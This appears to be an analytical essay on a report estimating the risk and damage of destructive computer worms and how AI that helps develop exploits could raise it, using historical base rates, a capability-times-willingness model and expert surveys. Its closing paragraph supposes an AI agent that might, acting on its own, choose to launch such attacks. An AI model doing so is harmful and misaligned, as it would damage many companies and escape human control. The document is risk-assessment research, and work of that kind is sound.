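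If worms released by individuals followed the same distribution, the chance of a loss that large would be 0.2% per harmful release, and the six large worms would imply about 2,900 harmful releases. These figures indicate only the scale, because the loss data cover every kind of cyber incident and a worm can hit thousands of companies at once. Including releases that did no harm would lower the chance per release.

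The dataset leaves out cases like EternalRocks, a worm from 2017. It used some of the same leaked tools as WannaCry but included nothing destructive, and its author shut it down within weeks, after it drew press attention. It isn't clear whether one person wrote it.

### The end of the early worms

No worm in the dataset released after 2004 has been attributed to an individual, even tentatively. In 2003 Microsoft introduced better email filtering and regular patches for known flaws. The next year it turned updates on by default in Windows XP, and the share of users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti also cite estimates that the average malicious program took about one person-month to write in 2000 and ten in 2018.

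They accept the decline as real despite doubting the damage figures, because they see no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time. But Mi2g's 46-fold growth looks like such a change. Inflated claims may have put some worms from 2003 over the threshold, while similar worms a decade later would have missed it. The infection counts are better evidence for the decline because they don't depend on cost estimates.

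Individuals released eight worms in the six years from 1999 to 2004 and none in the 19 years from 2005 to 2023, a change abrupt enough to justify treating the periods separately. Having no such worms in the second period is compatible with an annual chance of up to 15% at 95% confidence. The following table applies the corrections in turn.

| Correction | Chance that one release does at least $800 million of damage | Chance of at least one such worm in a year |
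|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27% |
| Remove worms with doubtful damage | 75% | 21% |
| Allow for uncertain authorship | 67–75% | 8–30% |
| Add the missing smaller worms | About 0.2% | 8–30% |
| Use only 2005 to 2023 | Unknown | 0–15% |

Counting the missing worms changes the estimated chance per release by a factor of several hundred but does not change the annual chance. Drift mainly affects the annual chance here, although better defences presumably also lowered each release's chance of success.

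The 2017 attacks don't belong with the worms released by individuals, because states carried them out. The states used tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built and that hackers leaked in April 2017. The NSA reportedly spent nearly a year on the most important one. The leak still provides some evidence about individuals. For a month or two, before most users had installed the fix, anyone could download the tools for free, yet no individual is known to have released anything as damaging as WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti conclude that even with the tools, the rest of the work was hard.

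### Capability, willingness and damage

A base rate of between 0% and 15% a year gives no hint of what would happen if AI made worms easier to write. Halstead and Righetti therefore estimate the risk from its causes. They consider worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many computers, which describes only four of the 17. For each class of attacker i, capability C is the chance that an actor in the class could launch such a worm within a year. Willingness W is the chance that at least one actor in the class would launch one if able. Then

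pᵢ = Cᵢ × Wᵢ

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = P(at least one attack) × D

where D is the damage from one attack. The model stops at the first major attack of the year, because that attack might lead to better defences or inspire imitators.

Capability has two parts: developing a powerful attack tool of the kind the NSA lost, which Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, and doing everything else. These are their median estimates without further progress in AI, with the resulting chance of an attack in the last column:

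| Class | Can develop the tool | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Attack within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional hacker | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of ten | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Combining the classes gives a 4.2% chance of at least one attack. With $10 billion of damage per attack, the expected loss is $420 million a year. Halstead and Righetti simulate the full range of each estimate, so multiplying medians only approximates their model's results.

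Individuals contribute almost nothing to the 4.2%, although they are the most willing, as shown mainly by the early worms. Halstead and Righetti count four to nine destructive worms released by individuals from 1998 to 2005. Given perhaps a million hobbyists worldwide, they consider it nearly certain that at least one would release another. The old cases are still useful for estimating how many hackers would try, although they are a bad guide to how much damage one could do today.

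### If AI supplied the missing skill

The report's capability bar is met if, in a hypothetical study, AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In the damage table, this case falls under specialised skill and a time of one month to a year. Three months is about 500 hours, far longer than any task in the suites that researchers use to measure cyber time horizons. By default, Halstead and Righetti assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards.

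If the professional hackers' 0.1% rises to 25% and nothing else changes, their chance of an attack becomes 1.7% and the total rises to 5.8%. If AI also did the rest of the work, their chance would be 21% and the total 25%. Halstead and Righetti think an AI model that could develop the tool would probably be good at the other tasks too, since both depend on coding ability. Most of the estimated increase depends on that assumption.

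The formula may also understate the risk from a large class. It treats all professional hackers as equally capable, so 25% means a one-in-four chance that all of them can carry out the whole attack, whereas the bar describes a world in which a quarter of them can. An average of 1.9 willing hackers a year, appearing independently, would give the 85% chance of at least one. If each has a 25% chance of being able to carry out the attack, the chance that at least one is both willing and able is 38%, not the formula's 21%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better.

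They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people answered in mid-2025 and 17 in a second round that winter. The first round asked directly about worms in 2026, with and without AI that met the bar:

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts, without and with the bar met | Superforecasters, without and with the bar met |
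|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | 12%, 41% | 5%, 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion, $67 billion | $10 billion, $33 billion |

Every row shows a three- to fivefold rise. The model, which counts only the first attack, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Everyone had read the same 16-page summary of the argument, so the similar ratios are less reassuring than independent estimates would be. The experts were people who happened to be available. Some had commented on drafts, and only four took part in the second round.

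That round covered capability and willingness, and the answers varied widely. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that some team of ten would be willing at 4%, while the median expert put it at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. With each group's medians, the formula gives an annual chance of an attack of 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters, even without better AI.

The median expert expected AI to reach the bar in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the report's summary (a later section has 2032 and 2030). Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. When they wrote, no version without strong safeguards was public, so they did not think the bar had been met. But they could not rule out that a freely downloadable model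 with the same abilities would meet it.

The model also omits some risks, including worms that change their own code after release. Scientific American reports that researchers working in an isolated virtual environment built an AI-powered prototype that can learn as it spreads.

### How far the record can check the model

Halstead and Righetti compare their estimates with a simple base rate. Two data-damaging worms did at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, which they convert to an annual chance of about 13% and an expected loss on the order of $1 billion a year. Two events in 16 years are compatible with an annual chance between 1.5% and 36%. That range includes the 4% from Halstead and Righetti's medians and the superforecasters' 26%, and only just excludes the experts' 38%. The range is too narrow, because both attacks followed from a single leak and so weren't independent.

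The base rate is stronger evidence against the survey's direct estimates of $10 billion to $15 billion a year without better AI. Halstead and Righetti reject these as implausible because they are about ten times what the record implies. But if losses are heavy-tailed, 16 years of low losses can be misleading. If a $100 billion worm had a 10% chance of occurring each year, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year, yet there would be a 19% chance of no such worm in 16 years.

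Unlike a count of past worms, the model provides a way to ask about changes that have no precedent. For instance, the median survey respondents thought that safeguards on AI models and a four-month head start for defenders would each lower the risk, though they disagreed about how much.

However, the model is about people who use AI. An AI agent instance acting on its own would need a sixth class, with its own capability and willingness. Tests can measure its capability. Halstead and Righetti could judge people's willingness by what hackers did when worms were easy to write, but that history is no evidence of what an AI agent would choose to do.
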